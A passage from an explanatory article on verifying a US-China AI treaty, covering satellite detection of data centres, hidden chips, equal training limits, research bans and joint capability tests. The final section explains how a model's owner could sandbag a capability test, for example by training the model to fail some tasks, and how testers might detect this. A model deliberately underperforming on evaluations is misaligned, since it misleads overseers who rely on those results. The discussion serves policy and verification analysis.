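| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Close to none |

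Verification papers often give 10,000 H100-equivalents as the smallest site that outsiders can reliably find. *How to Catch a GPU* bases this figure on a single analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to pick out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below. But only four sites were below 10 megawatts, and the largest of those was 3.2 megawatts, so the program was not tested on any site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, and may well find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether agencies could locate sites of about 1,000.

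All of this assumes that no government is trying to hide data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if one is, outsiders cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site on the seabed could house a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. Its builders would struggle to conceal the construction, but once the site was running, it would be hard to detect without underwater microphones nearby. A disused mine might be a better place to cheat, because the digging would look like ordinary mining and technicians could reach the chips to repair them.

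The amount of computing power that can escape satellite detection will also grow. Satellites detect a site's cooling, which depends on its power use, and the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. After two years of that trend, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

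Ordinary computers are a smaller worry, because no government could use enough of them to train a leading model without being noticed. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that secretly training one such model without AI chips would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

### The 1.5 per cent that Plan A would miss

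The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and investigators could find most of the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

If China has 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, the missing 1.5 per cent is 27,000, enough to fill two or three sites near the smallest size that satellites can detect. The number would grow with the industry. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the world has 200 million by the start of 2029.

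Investigators also could not confirm that they had found 98.5 per cent of the chips, however well they searched, without knowing the total, which the two sides dispute. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million chips, nearly 50 times the 27,000 that Plan A expects investigators to miss. With full access to Chinese buyers, investigators might still find almost all the chips and could report how many they had found, but the share would remain an estimate.

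Whether the missing chips matter depends on what a covert project could do with them. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a project with 1.5 per cent of China's compute would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within about ten years.

The calculation depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 1.5 per cent of today's chips could do in just under four years what all of them can do now. Plan A is therefore meant to slow the discovery of better methods and let progress come mainly from additional chips, which a covert project cannot get.

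Readers doubted that this would work in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. One predicted that overworked regulators would at best halve the pace, which would stretch the four years to nearly eight. Another pointed out that a covert project could read the research that Plan A requires companies to publish. A third argued that fear of AI would not remove the temptation to cheat, because two frightened governments would agree on a lower limit but each would still gain by secretly exceeding it.

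Others thought the danger was overstated. Hidden chips wear out, perhaps after five years, and a cheat who could not buy replacements would run short. The project would also have to stay hidden from spies and whistleblowers the whole time. These points are reasonable, but none puts a firm limit on what a hidden project could achieve.

### What a declaration would give away

A register of chips would reveal much more than the total. Serial numbers could let Nvidia trace a smuggled chip to its first buyer and expose the people who brought it to China. If the register included chips used by armed forces or intelligence agencies, it would show roughly how much each of them relied on AI. It would also reveal whether a country had overstated how many chips it had or was secretly holding more.

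The list of locations is the most sensitive part, because it would also serve as a list of targets. Plan A deliberately uses this to discourage cheating, since each side could destroy the other's chips if it was willing to lose its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the two countries would not be equally vulnerable. If the American economy came to depend more on AI than the Chinese one, Beijing might gain by destroying both sides' chips. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar, which can clearly show incoming missiles, whereas warnings about AI would come from experts who disagree with one another.

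Better technology could let inspections expose fewer secrets. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects investment in research to reduce both the cost and the security concerns. But the technology would not keep a site's location secret from inspectors, who need to know where it is to visit it.

### Whether the leader would sign

Plan A lets AI companies keep training better models up to a shared ceiling, which the United States and China raise together and by the same amount. Everyone can use the results. Critics ask how the United States would keep its lead under these rules. If nobody may go beyond the best American model, Chinese companies can still catch up with it, and if the deal then collapses, the race restarts with the two countries level.

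The plan has no real answer to this, because it deliberately gives up the lead. Astral Codex Ten explains that China would agree partly because it is losing and "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The United States would agree because its leaders had come to fear the race itself. Defenders of the plan add that by 2040 better monitoring would have shown that no covert project existed, which would at least make a secret Chinese lead unlikely.

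Plan A therefore leaves the balance out of the treaty but still depends on what each government believes about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that China's leaders would accept such intrusive inspections to escape a defeat they do not expect. In the discussion below it, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but replied that the United States would then have more. That is true, but both governments need enough reason to sign at the same time. The plan works best if Chinese leaders believe they are falling behind and American leaders are worried enough to sign despite being ahead.

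### Equal limits on training runs

The other approach is to write terms that apply equally whoever is ahead. Under the MIRI draft, no country may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. Training runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Because the draft sets the same ceiling for both countries, an error in counting either country's chips would not change what that country is allowed to do. The draft still needs its register of chips to check compliance.

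The limits would not affect the two countries equally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even Chinese companies have already exceeded the training limit. Both countries could keep running their old models. The best of those are American, and China could not legally train a model to match them, so Beijing might see the arrangement as a freeze that preserved the gap. Washington would object to losing most of the benefit of owning far more chips, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

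The governments would also have to agree on how high to set the ceiling on training runs. Four published proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. A ceiling at the upper end might place no limit on a country that has few chips.

An equal limit on compute could also favor developers with better secret training methods. A company whose private methods need only a third of the usual compute can build a better model under the same limit. If training methods keep improving at their recent rate, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run three years from now will produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute to train today.

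### Bans on particular activities

The MIRI draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, because better methods would otherwise make its limits on training obsolete. A ban like this doesn't require an estimate of either country's strength, but the parties would have to agree on what it covers and find out whether anyone was breaking it.

Violations of limits on AI research would be difficult to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a party that cheated would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to notice.

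Scher lists 28 possible ways to check, and many involve people instead of machines. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could also pay whistleblowers, as American financial regulators do. These methods will lose much of their value if AI systems take over the research, since a copy of a program is easier to hide than a scientist and will not report violations.

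Bans on military uses of AI would not require agreement on who has more chips, but secrecy becomes an obstacle sooner than it does with limits on chips. Harack expects detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles.

### Phased limits and reviews

If the data are poor at first, an agreement can start by limiting only what is well documented. Scher and colleagues suggest an alternative timetable in which governments declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days. They compare this to the 1963 test ban, which left out underground explosions. They acknowledge that the timetable gives governments longer to hide their smaller clusters.

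The parties would still have to decide what triggers each new stage. If the next stage must wait for agreed data, a government that prefers the current stage can keep disputing the figures, as the Warsaw Pact did for years at the MBFR talks. If the next stage starts on a fixed date, a government may have to accept limits before it trusts the count.

A review clause would let the parties correct a limit that turned out to be wrong. In the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body can change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. As training methods improve, an unchanged limit permits more capable models every year, so a government that wants looser rules only has to veto any tightening.

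Plan A is less helpful on this point. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The dispute ends when the two presidents shout at each other and Xi gives way. The critique objects that a treaty should provide a procedure for settling such disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that even open-ended bargaining would be better with full information, and that it would welcome a better design.

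### Joint capability tests

The two governments could also test their models together, a possibility Chinese state television raised this autumn. If both sides agreed on the tasks and scoring beforehand, the measured gap would at least no longer depend on whose benchmarks the testers used, as it did for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

A model's owner can make it do badly on a test by submitting an older version, allowing it less computing time, or training it to fail at certain tasks. Going by the American government's results, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. If OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 fail one in three of the tasks it could do, that score would have fallen to 62 per cent. On the American testers' scale, its lead over V4 Pro would have shrunk from 460 points to about 85, or from eight months to less than two.

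Whether a government would want to cheat by raising or lowering its model's test score depends on the agreement's terms. Under a ceiling on capability, every owner wants a low score, to stay within the limit. Under a freeze that uses the first test as the baseline, a government would want a high score on that test, to leave room for improvement, and low scores on later ones. If the test only compared the two countries, the leader might want to look weaker to avoid alarming its rival, while the follower might want to look stronger to get better terms.

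Testers would detect some underperformance. If a company also sold the model, the other side could buy access and compare the results. Testers who had the model itself could train it further to see whether hidden abilities appeared. But they could also copy it, and few governments would give a rival their best model for testing. Tests of hacking ability carry another risk, because each task could show the other side which software flaws the testers know about.

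Joint tests would therefore be more useful for released models than for secret ones. They could also help enforce a research ban. Scher suggests testing models for improvements that their declared training cannot explain, which could point to forbidden work. But a company that had made a discovery through such work would have a strong incentive to withhold the improved model from testing.
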